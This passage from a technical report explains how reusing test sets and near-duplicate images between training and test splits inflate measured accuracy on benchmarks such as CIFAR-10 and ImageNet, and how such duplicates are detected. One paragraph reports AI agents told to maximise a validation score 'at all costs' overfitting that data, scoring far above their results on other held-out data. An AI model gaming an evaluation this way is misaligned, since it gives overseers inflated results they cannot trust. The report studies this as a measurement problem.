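The analyst learns only that a model has not overfitted if it passes the check, and if it fails, the noise hides the effect of any single example. This applies differential privacy to the held-out set instead of the training set. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) notes that people can use the method without understanding the privacy theory behind it. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies within its 4-point tolerance of the true values. When 20 of the features carried a signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

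The method is hard to use with the networks in this report. A network that fits its training set perfectly has a training accuracy of 100%, so a held-out accuracy of 90% fails the check every time and uses up the budget. The proof allows other starting estimates, such as a score on a separate validation split, but that requires more images. The guarantee is also very conservative. With the theorem's constants, answering 30 queries to within 10 percentage points takes about 1.2 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiments than the proof requires.

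An easier way to limit leakage is to report less. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents write and run training code, and told them after each attempt only whether it had beaten the best so far. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation images, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores.

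### Why benchmarks hold up better than the worst case

The worst case requires extracting information about individual labels, which ordinary tuning does badly. To test how much information a tuned model carries, Bertran and colleagues compressed an agent's best strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words) and gave it to a fresh agent that did not have the validation images. The fresh agents largely matched the original results across eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A short recipe, such as a choice of network, optimiser and batch size, can hold little information about quirks of the validation images.

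When the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on other held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt.

Having more classes also makes it harder to inflate accuracy by reusing a split. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many queries with $m$ classes as with two to inflate accuracy by the same amount. Their best attack on ImageNet, which used a good model to narrow each image to a few likely classes, inflated accuracy by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 queries.

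### Rebuilding the test sets

By 2018 researchers had been tuning networks against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for about a decade. To check the effect of this reuse, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each dataset and tested existing models on the new sets. The ImageNet one has 10,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 one has 2,000 from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from.

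| Model | Test set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with automatic augmentation | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Random features, not a deep network | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
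| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Besides the fall of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed on either. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. With $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ for the error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for the error over everything their two sources could supply,

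$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first term is the effect of tuning to the old test set, the middle term is the effect of any difference between the sources, and the last term is sampling error on the new images. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point, so it cannot explain the drop.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, even though they came after the most tuning to the old ones, which is evidence against tuning as the main cause of the drop. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was close to 1.69 times the old accuracy minus 72.7 points, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet it corresponded to 1.1. Retuning also recovered very little accuracy. In the 2018 study, Recht and colleagues tried 175 combinations of settings for a VGG network, and the best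 raised its accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 images only from 85.25% to 85.84%. Near-duplicates between the original CIFAR-10 training and test sets could explain at most one point of the drop.

The remaining explanation is the difference between the sources, and an experiment on ImageNet shows that a small difference is enough. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers to pick out the images that showed a given class, and recorded the share of workers who picked each image. They then built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr images. Workers picked the images in the first set 73% of the time on average, close to the 71% for the original validation images, and accuracy on this set was about 12 points lower than on the original validation set. Accuracy was 3 points lower on a second set, where the average was 85%, and 2 points higher on a third, where it was 93%.

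In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that much of the drop in accuracy on the replicated ImageNet test set came from noise in the measured share of workers who judged that an image matched its label. With as few as ten workers per image, some images reached a given share partly by luck and were harder than they seemed. The same selection bias favours a lucky model when models are chosen by validation score. After remeasuring the shares and correcting for this bias, they could explain all but about 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points.

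The evidence against harmful tuning is good but incomplete. If reusing the test set had raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking and the slope would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require new images from exactly the original source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) comes closer to that test. It covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants could repeatedly check their progress on one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

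### Choosing settings on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues measured the inflation directly. For CIFAR-10 they pooled all 60,000 images. In each run they drew 60,000 training images from the pool with replacement, so some images appeared several times and about 37% not at all. They split the unused images into equal validation and test sets, trained a network with 30 random combinations of settings, and selected the best model by validation accuracy and, separately, the best by test accuracy, which textbooks forbid. They did this 30 times for each of eight network designs and repeated the experiment on a simplified digit dataset and three language tasks, training 36,000 models in total.

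The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so the model that scores best on validation and the model that scores best on test should be equally good on average. Any average difference between their test scores is therefore inflation from selecting a model on the test set.

| Task | Test examples | Inflation (points) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
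| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
| Judging grammar | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Detecting paraphrases | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| Digits as one-dimensional signals | 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |

On CIFAR-10, the inflation from choosing a network by its test score is about a fifth to a third of what 30 unrelated networks of equal quality would produce. On the smallest test set, it is a third to two thirds. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing by validation score and choosing by test score led to the same test score, almost always because both rules picked the same network. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 new images of Recht and colleagues, the test winners no longer had an advantage, scoring 86.12% against 86.16% for the validation winners.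 Choosing directly on those 2,000 images raised the score to 86.55%.

Tuning every model on the test set left the ranking of the eight designs unchanged on three tasks, and swapped one pair of close neighbours on each of the other two. CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because its eight designs differed too much in accuracy for tuning to reorder them. On the other four tasks, where the ranking could change, 17 of 32 designs overtook a rival when the researchers tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on the validation set. Comparing a score from test-set tuning with one from validation tuning is therefore unfair even when the inflation is small. The researchers drew the settings at random, and a search that learns from earlier scores could inflate the result more.

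### With a few hundred images

For example, someone with 400 labelled images might want to compare 30 settings and expect about 80% accuracy. Five-fold cross-validation on all 400 images gives a standard error of about 2 points. If the 30 networks were unrelated, choosing the best would inflate its score by about 4 points. If the shares measured by Fregonara and colleagues apply here, the real inflation is between 1 and 2.5 points.

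The alternative is to hold out 100 images as a test set. That removes the inflation, but the standard error is still 4 points and a quarter of the images can't be used for training. The cross-validated score has a standard error of 2 points, so it is closer to the truth on average as long as its bias is below about 3.5 points. This makes it the better estimate after a modest search, though it is more likely to be too high than too low.

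A separate test set is worth its cost in some cases:

- The search has run through hundreds of settings, or each choice depended on the last score.
- Someone will rely on the figure to decide whether the network is good enough, so an optimistic error would do harm.
- New images are easy to collect from the place where the network will be used. They cost no training images, and they also reveal a shift in the data that cross-validation would miss.

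Nested cross-validation is another option when images are scarcer than computing time. It holds out one fold, runs the entire search by cross-validation on the rest, tests the best setting on the held-out fold, and repeats this for every fold. With five folds at both levels and 30 settings, it takes 755 training runs, compared with 150 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

Searching longer can lead to a worse network as well as an inflated score. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed published tuning runs, mostly on tabular data rather than images. Among runs where tuning had found a real improvement at some point, about 60% ended with the best network found. In about 10%, the final choice was worse on test data than the first setting tried. The researchers consider the risk greatest for small datasets. With 400 images, a default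 setting that trails the winner by less than a standard error may well be as good.

In Lévesque's experiments on 118 datasets, holding out an extra set of examples to choose the best hyperparameter setting made the final models worse. Drawing a new random split for each setting made them better, especially with a single validation split, because no setting could then win by suiting one particular set of held-out examples.

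## How near-duplicates across the split change measured accuracy

A random split can put copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 of its 60,000 images in the training set, so if a test image has a near-duplicate in the collection, there is a five-in-six chance that the network trained on it. A network that fits its whole training set has learned the near-duplicate's label, and it gives the test image that label because the two look almost the same. If the labels agree, the answer counts as correct, even if the network could not have recognised the object in a new photograph.

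A modified copy of a validation image in the training set can also raise measured accuracy. Web images circulate in cropped, resized and recoloured versions, and data augmentation trains the network to give such versions the same label. The ResNet paper's CIFAR-10 training shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrored it half the time, giving 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions. Each image went through the network about 164 times, so any one version had roughly a 64% chance of appearing, and a very similar one almost certainly appeared.

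In some tasks, even two quite different photographs count as near-duplicates because they have the same correct answer. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2023) examined the two most popular datasets for reading licence plates, where the same plate often appears in both the training and test images. Six well-known models read substantially fewer plates correctly when no plate appeared in both sets.

### The mixture formula

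Let $q$ be the share of test images with a duplicate in the training set. Let $a_{\text{dup}}$ be the network's accuracy on those images and $a_{\text{clean}}$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-q)\, a_{\text{clean}} + q\, a_{\text{dup}}$$

Subtracting $a_{\text{clean}}$ from both sides gives the distortion:

$$\text{measured accuracy} - a_{\text{clean}} = q\,(a_{\text{dup}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

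Duplicates raise the score if the network does better on them than on clean images, and lower it if the network does worse. The rise can't exceed $q$, the fraction of test images with duplicates, times the error rate on clean images, because the accuracy on duplicates, $a_{\text{dup}}$, can't exceed 100%. If 5% of the test images have duplicates and the network gets 80% of the clean images right, the score can be at most one percentage point too high.

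The formula compares two groups of images, which may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the duplicates. Measuring the effect of the duplicates themselves requires a second training run with them removed from the training set. The effect is the difference between the two runs' accuracy on the validation images that had duplicates.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, compared each CIFAR test image with its closest training image and judged the pairs by eye. They found a duplicate in the training set for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 of the 10,000 in CIFAR-100. The usual figures of 3.3% and 10% also include 39 and 104 duplicates within the test sets. Most duplicates were the same camera shot processed differently, such as with a colour shift or a change of scale. CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates.

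Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates than CIFAR-10 because its classes are narrower. It is probably easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees. The cockroach class had the most, with 33 duplicates among its 100 test images.

On the test images with a duplicate in the training set, a ResNet-110 had an error rate of 0% for CIFAR-10 and 2.9% for CIFAR-100. On the full test sets its error rates were 5.3% and 26.1%. Writing the formula in terms of error gives the rate on the clean CIFAR-100 images:

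$$\frac{26.05 - 0.0891 \times 2.9}{1 - 0.0891} = 28.3\%$$

The duplicates therefore raised the network's measured accuracy about 2.3 points above its accuracy on clean images. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a clean error of 5.4%, a difference of only 0.15 points.

Barz and Denzler then built the duplicate-free test sets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100. They kept the clean test images and replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets. They trained six networks on the original training images and tested each on the old and new test sets. The table gives error rates in percent.

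| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91 | 6.43 | 27.82 | 31.34 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26 | 5.77 | 26.05 | 29.24 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.89 | 4.25 | 18.95 | 21.48 |
| DenseNet | 3.90 | 4.20 | 18.62 | 21.02 |
| ResNeXt | 3.56 | 3.95 | 18.38 | 20.84 |
| PyramidNet | 3.58 | 4.00 | 17.05 | 19.38 |

Error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points for CIFAR-100. The paper's abstract describes a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%", but these figures are relative increases in error. For example, PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.33 points, which is 13.7% of its original 17.05%, while its accuracy fell from 82.95% to 80.62%.

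ResNet-110's error rises more than the formula predicts on both datasets. It is 29.2% on ciFAIR-100, compared with a predicted 28.3%, and 5.8% on ciFAIR-10, compared with a predicted 5.4%. The clean images are the same in both versions of each dataset, so the extra errors must come from the replacements. This implies that ResNet-110 got roughly 38% of the CIFAR-100 replacements and 17% of the CIFAR-10 replacements wrong, well above its error on the clean images.

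Barz and Denzler took care to avoid a bias in the difficulty of their replacement images, but the pictures left in Tiny Images seem to be mostly harder. Recht and colleagues drew their 2,000 new CIFAR-10 test images from the same collection, and a ResNet-110 misclassified 14.8% of them. Unless the duplicated images were unusually hard to begin with, most of the rise in error on ciFAIR-10 comes from harder replacements rather than from removing the duplicates. On ciFAIR-100, removing the duplicates accounts for about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point rise.

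The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only Wide ResNet and DenseNet, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places.

Duplicates that every network classifies correctly add the same amount to every score, so they shrink the differences between networks without changing the ranking. By the formula, the differences should be multiplied by $1-q$, which is 0.91 for CIFAR-100. Plain-11 and PyramidNet were 10.8 points apart on CIFAR-100 and 12.0 points apart on ciFAIR-100, a ratio of 0.90.

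Recht and colleagues found many more duplicates in CIFAR-10 than ciFAIR-10 replaces, about 800 test images or 8% of the test set. They counted a pair only if it showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for zoom, stretching, small shifts and changes of colour. Their count is probably higher because they searched more widely, inspecting the ten nearest training images for every test image under each of two measures of similarity. If they are right, several hundred near-duplicates remain in ciFAIR-10.

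Even so, the effect on accuracy is small. Recht and colleagues considered a network with 93% accuracy on the original test set that gets every duplicate right:

$$0.93 = 0.92 \times a_{\text{clean}} + 0.08 \times 1.00$$

This gives a clean accuracy of 92.4%, so the duplicates add 0.6 points. By the same calculation, they add 0.14 points for a network with 98.4% accuracy, the highest in the study.

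### ImageNet, where exact copies have different labels

In ImageNet, exact copies of validation images in the training set lower measured accuracy. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found in *When does dough become a bagel?* that 797 of the 50,000 validation images also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set. Some appear more than once, making 831 training copies in total, and every copy has a different label from the matching validation image. ImageNet's creators had evidently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes.

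Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, removed the 797 copied images from the validation set and recalculated the accuracy of two models. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%. By the mixture formula, the model had classified only about 27% of the copied images correctly.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared images by their features instead of pixel by pixel and found 789 validation images with a practically identical training image. A ResNet-50 scored 29.2% on the 778 pairs where the two labels differed and 100% on the 11 where they matched. Its accuracy on the whole validation set was 80.4%.

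Eleven images are too few to show much, because a network with 80% accuracy would get all of them right about 9% of the time. A looser threshold raised the total to 1,680 images. The ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.1% of the 812 with a same-label twin and 31.0% of the other 868.

#### Memorised labels and ambiguous labels

Ambiguous images could also explain the low scores that Ramos and colleagues read as proof that the networks memorised the leaked images. An image that ended up in two classes often fits both. For example, a dog may look like either of two similar breeds. Even a network that had never trained on the copy would often choose the "wrong" class.

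The second model Kisel and colleagues tested, OpenCLIP, helps separate these explanations. It learned to match web images with their accompanying text, and it classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits best. It was not trained as a classifier on ImageNet's labels, so it had little opportunity to memorise them, although its web training data include some of the same pictures.

When Kisel and colleagues removed the 797 copied images, OpenCLIP's accuracy still rose by 0.66 points, from 84.61% to 85.27%, compared with a gain of 0.95 points for EfficientNetV2. Roughly two thirds of EfficientNetV2's gain therefore comes from the images themselves, most likely their ambiguous labels. Memorised labels could explain the remaining 0.29 points, though the two models also differ in other ways.

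Vasudevan and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the copies from the training set and retraining two networks. One was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, and the other was ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion weights, pretrained on a much larger collection. The table compares accuracy on the copied images across the studies. The figures for EfficientNetV2 and OpenCLIP are calculated with the mixture formula.

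| Network | Copies in ImageNet training | Accuracy on all validation images | Accuracy on the 797 copied images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 76.0% | 40.2% |
| ViT-3B | Yes | 89.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-3B | No | 89.4% | 45.1% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Yes | 85.6% | about 27% |
| OpenCLIP | No ImageNet label training | 84.6% | about 44% |

ResNet-50 scored 13 points higher on these images when trained without the copies, which is good evidence that it had memorised some of the conflicting labels. But it still scored far below the 77% it reached on the rest of the validation set. Memorisation explains about a quarter of the original 50-point gap. The comparison with OpenCLIP suggests a similar share, just under a third.

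The rest seems to come from the labels. Vasudevan and colleagues had a list of every acceptable label for some of the validation images, covering 331 of the training copies. Of these copies, 219 (66%) had an acceptable training label. When they counted any acceptable label as correct, ResNet-50's accuracy on the copied images rose from 26.9% to 80.1%, even though its training set included the copies.

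ResNet-50 gave the validation label for 27% of the validation images whose near-duplicates in the training set have a different label. A network that always repeated the training label would have scored 0% on these images, so ResNet-50 had not memorised every copy.

Retraining without the copies left overall accuracy unchanged, because a 13-point change on 1.6% of the images shifts the total by only 0.2 points, which is within the ordinary variation between training runs. Dropping those images from the validation set raised EfficientNetV2's accuracy by nearly a full point. Most of that gain comes from removing badly labelled images, so it is not a measure of how much memorisation affects accuracy.

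#### Near-duplicates in ImageNet

Most near-duplicates in ImageNet have the same label as their twin, so they should raise measured accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found 812 of these same-label images. If ResNet-50 would otherwise have matched its 81% accuracy on images without a twin, they add about 0.25 points to its score. This is probably an overestimate, since the images may show easily recognised objects that the model would classify correctly anyway.

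Kisel and colleagues found a smaller effect. They identified 269 validation images that were altered versions of training images or showed the same object from a slightly different angle. Removing them raised EfficientNetV2's accuracy from 85.56% to 85.59% and OpenCLIP's from 84.61% to 84.63%.

The number of near-duplicates found depends heavily on the search method. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) found 890 ImageNet validation images with a near-duplicate in the training set, but such searches may miss related images. Vasudevan and colleagues describe a validation photograph of two terriers playing whose ten closest training images all show the same two dogs, each under one of two labels. In the planetarium class, 34 of the 50 validation images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. A network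 that has learned to recognise that building will do well on the class even if it cannot recognise other planetariums.

### When duplicates change little

A near-duplicate of a test image in the training set helps the network classify that image only if the duplicate's label is more reliable than the network's own prediction. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, tested this with photographs of data-centre hardware. An AI model had labelled their training images, and people had labelled the test images. They began with a training set with no near-duplicates of test images, then put the near-duplicates back, so that 37% of the test images had one.

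Accuracy on the human labels rose by less than 0.1 points. Accuracy on the AI model's labels rose by 3.0 points, equivalent to about 8 points on the images with near-duplicates. The network had learned to repeat the AI model's label for each group of near-duplicates, even when that label was wrong.

The lack of a gain on human labels makes sense. The AI model agreed with the human labels on 66.2% of the test images, so repeating its labels could hardly improve on the 64.3% that a classifier scored when trained without the near-duplicates. The result also means that a benchmark with heavy leakage can still give an accurate score, but only if its test labels are independent of its training labels.

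Duplicates also change measured accuracy little when the network would have classified nearly every image correctly without them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, studied datasets of pictures made from program files, usually by drawing each byte as a grey pixel. Classifiers sort these pictures into families of malicious software. Programs in one family share much of their code, so many of the pictures are nearly identical.

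In two of these datasets, Malimg and MalNet-Tiny, about a third of the test images have a near-duplicate in the training set. Larson and Leach trained a ResNet-50 on a random split of each, then on a split with no near-duplicates.

| Dataset | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, no near-duplicates | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 99.6% | 99.1% | 0.5 ± 0.6 points |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7% | 70.3% | 8.4 ± 1.9 points |

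Duplicates in a third of the Malimg test images could raise measured accuracy by at most 0.3 points, because the error on duplicate-free images is only about 1%. In MalNet-Tiny, where that error is about 30%, duplicates could raise accuracy by 10 points or more.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Larson and Leach kept the test set free of near-duplicates and trained on the remaining images with and without the duplicates among them. Keeping the duplicates made the training set up to 2.3 times as large but changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points in the five datasets they examined. The drop in accuracy therefore came almost entirely from test images no longer having near-duplicates in the training set.

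They also checked whether the leaked images were just easier. On every dataset, ResNet-50 got at least 94% of them right. In MalNet-Tiny, its accuracy on the other test images was still about 21 points lower after they adjusted for the mix of malware types. This supports memorisation, although the leaked images could still be easier than others of the same type.

### Whether larger networks gain more

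A network can benefit from near-duplicates in the test set only if it can fit individual training images. Once it can, extra capacity brings no further gain from duplicates. If two networks both classify every duplicate correctly, the formula implies that each gains $q$ times its error on clean images in measured accuracy, so the weaker network gains more points. This fits the CIFAR-100 results, where Plain-11's error rose by 3.5 points on the duplicate-free test set and PyramidNet's by 2.3.

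Larson and Leach found little difference between modern networks. On MalNet-Tiny, removing the near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for ResNet-50, 7.9 for DenseNet-121 and 8.3 for a vision transformer. Much simpler methods lost more. One has no trained weights, but memorises the whole training set by storing it and copies the label of the most similar image. Its accuracy fell by between 17 and 34 points across the five datasets with a clear drop.

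On ImageNet, network size is also a poor guide to how much near-duplicates affect accuracy. Removing the conflicting copies improved ResNet-50's accuracy on those images by 13 points, but improved that of the far larger ViT-3B by less than 3. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest this may be because they trained ViT-3B on ImageNet for only ten epochs after pretraining.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) provides evidence that the effect of duplicates depends on a model's capacity to fit individual examples. Roth added copies of test examples to the training data of six standard algorithms, using tables of numbers instead of images. With 10% duplication, the effect was smallest for naive Bayes, which learns only broad statistics for each class, and three times as large for decision trees, which can keep splitting until they fit every example. The effect is the average gain divided by its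 spread across datasets, so it reflects consistency as well as size. Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to images.

Duplicates are therefore most misleading in a comparison between a network that memorises and one that does not. Suppose 10% of the test images have duplicates. Network A gets 80% of clean images right and all of the duplicates, so it scores 82%. Network B memorises nothing and gets 81.5% of both groups right, so it scores 81.5%. Network A ranks higher, although B is better on new images. (The figures are invented.)

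All six networks in the CIFAR comparison could fit the entire training set, so their stable ranking does not rule out that duplicates favour networks able to memorise them. Barz and Denzler suggest that this bias may already have kept researchers from publishing smaller networks that generalise equally well but cannot memorise the duplicates.

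## Finding near-duplicates and splitting by group

Benchmarks contain far too many pairs of images to check for duplicates by eye. CIFAR-10 alone has 500 million pairs of one test image and one training image. Searches therefore run in stages, with fast tests on the whole collection followed by slower, more careful tests on a short list of candidates.

### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. Identical files always get the same code, and with functions such as MD5 and SHA-256, different files practically never share one by accident. To find identical files, a program reads each image once to compute its code, then sorts the codes so that matching ones are side by side.

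Comparing file hashes misses a duplicate if even one byte differs. Saving an image again as a JPEG changes the hash, and so does editing the date stored in the file. Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file fixes the date problem, but JPEG compression still changes the hash because it alters the pixels.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, counted exact and near-duplicates between the training and test images of two public collections of brain scans. In the SARTAJ collection, 88 of the 394 test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images, but 259 had a near-duplicate in the training set. In the Nickparvar collection, none of the 1,600 test images was an exact copy, but 460 had a near-duplicate. Exact hashes alone would have found about a third of the leaked images in SARTAJ and none in Nickparvar.

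### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a code that stays almost the same when the picture changes slightly. The difference hash, or dHash, is one of the simplest:

1. Shrink the image to a grey picture 9 pixels wide and 8 pixels high.
2. Compare each pixel with the one to its right. Write 1 if the right-hand pixel is brighter and 0 if it is not.
3. Each row gives eight bits, so the eight rows give a 64-bit code.

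The difference hash (dHash) shrinks the image and compares each pixel with the one to its right, writing 1 if the right one is brighter and 0 otherwise. A row with brightness values 10, 20, 20, 50, 40, 30, 60, 70 and 65 gives 10100110. Brightening the whole image by the same amount leaves the code unchanged, and the shrinking averages away most of the damage from JPEG compression. The average hash (aHash) compares each pixel with the mean of the image, and the perceptual hash (pHash) records which coarse patterns of light and dark the image contains.

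The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ. A program treats two images as near-duplicates if the distance is at most some threshold, such as 5 bits out of 64. If the bits of unrelated images were independent coin flips, two codes would differ in 32 bits on average, and the chance of a distance of 5 or less would be about one in two trillion.

Vangala and colleagues ran dHash with a threshold of 5 on a set of children's chest X-rays that has no duplicates across its split, and it flagged 93% of the test images as leaked. Chest X-rays all have a similar layout of light and dark, so different images get similar hashes.

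Vangala and colleagues replaced the hash with a correlation of pixels. They shrank each scan to 64 by 64 grey pixels, subtracted its mean, scaled it to unit length and took the dot product of every pair. Scans that differ only in brightness and contrast score 1. At a threshold of 0.98, this method flagged none of the chest X-rays. On Nickparvar, the count fell only from 460 images at 0.98 to 432 at 0.995, as one would expect if the matches were real copies. The method compares pixels at fixed positions, so it would usually miss a cropped or mirrored copy.

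Perceptual hashes also miss many real copies. The mirror image of the example row gives 10011000, which differs from the original in five of eight bits, so one row can use up the whole threshold. *MONET* (2026), a paper on cleaning a large text-to-image dataset, reports that flips, crops and colour shifts can push the pHash distance into the range of unrelated images, so no threshold separates the two. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that noise and slight distortion between two scans of the same document page often change the hash. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes a manual check of 5,000 pairs of medical images, of which a perceptual hash had flagged 1,000. The flagged pairs were reliable, but the hash missed many real duplicates. The code also depends on how the software loads, rotates and resizes the file, so two teams can get different codes from one image.

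Requiring two hashes to agree reduces false matches but misses more copies. *FecalFed* (2026), a study of poultry disease, merged photographs from several public collections and removed an image when both its aHash and its pHash were within 5 bits of another's. This removed 7,743 of 16,513 images. In 19 of the duplicate groups, the same picture had contradictory disease labels.

### Embeddings

The last stages of a trained network turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Images with similar content get similar lists, even when their pixels do not line up. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine similarity

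$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Computing the embeddings takes one pass of every image through the network, usually on a graphics processor. For large collections, software such as Faiss then builds an index that finds the nearest neighbours of an image quickly.

Ramos and colleagues measured the errors of such a detector before using it on ImageNet. They took 5,000 photographs from a collection of 31,783, made altered copies of them (with rotations, flips, crops, blur, noise, shrinking and changes of colour), and computed embeddings with CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

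| Threshold | Untouched copies found | Altered copies found | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | at most 0.00002% |

Their counts of leaked images are therefore lower bounds. They chose the thresholds to avoid false matches and describe the results as conservative. The test probably overstates how much they missed, though, because some of the alterations, such as rotating a photograph by 135 degrees or inverting its colours, must be rare on the web. The embeddings separate copies from unrelated images much better than the table suggests. An altered copy scored higher than an unrelated pair about 98% of the time, so most of the misses come from the strict threshold.

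A looser threshold quickly produces more false matches. The error rate in the last column is per pair, and ImageNet has 64 billion pairs of one validation image and one training image. The rate measured at a threshold of 0.95 would give about 13,000 false matches. That rate evidently does not carry over exactly to ImageNet, since Ramos and colleagues found only 1,680 matched validation images in total, but a rate that looks negligible on a small collection can produce far more false matches than real duplicates in a large one.

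Researchers disagree about which network to use. Ramos and colleagues preferred CLIP to DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, because DINOv2 was less robust to crops, flips and rotations, although it was the most robust to changes of colour. Kisel and colleagues first tried CLIP on ImageNet, but switched to DINOv2 because the results were unsatisfactory. Taking candidate duplicates from both networks would be safer than relying on either alone.

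*MONET* describes a third option, a network called SSCD trained specifically to recognise copies. For each image, the MONET pipeline retrieves the 64 nearest neighbours and removes near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.75 or more. On a standard test of copy detection, about 90% of the pairs above that threshold are real copies. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* supplements CLIP similarity with a comparison of the text on the two pages and a count of matching local details. This pipeline found 82.9% of the duplicates in its validation sample with no false matches.

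### Checking candidates by eye

Embeddings also place different photographs of similar things close together, so the last stage is usually a person looking at pairs. The CIFAR search by Barz and Denzler is a good example of how this works. They trained a small network on CIFAR's own training images, with augmentation, so that its embeddings would change little under the shifts and recolourings that produce near-duplicates. For each test image they found the closest training image, and sorted the pairs from most to least similar. An annotator saw the two images, their distance and a picture of the pixel differences, and put the pair into one of four categories:

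- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- **Near-duplicate:** both images come from the same camera shot, with different processing.
- **Very similar:** the images differ, but a viewer notices only at second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

Barz and Denzler counted the first three as duplicates. They considered using a distance threshold alone but rejected it because it would have produced many false positives.

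The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row, which avoided most of the 10,000 comparisons but could end the search too early. If 5% of the remaining pairs were duplicates, spread evenly, the chance that the next 20 would all be different is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. This may partly explain why Barz and Denzler found 286 duplicated test images in CIFAR-10, while the wider search by Recht and colleagues found about 800. Because Barz and Denzler used only one annotator, they also could not measure how consistently a person separates "very similar" from "different".

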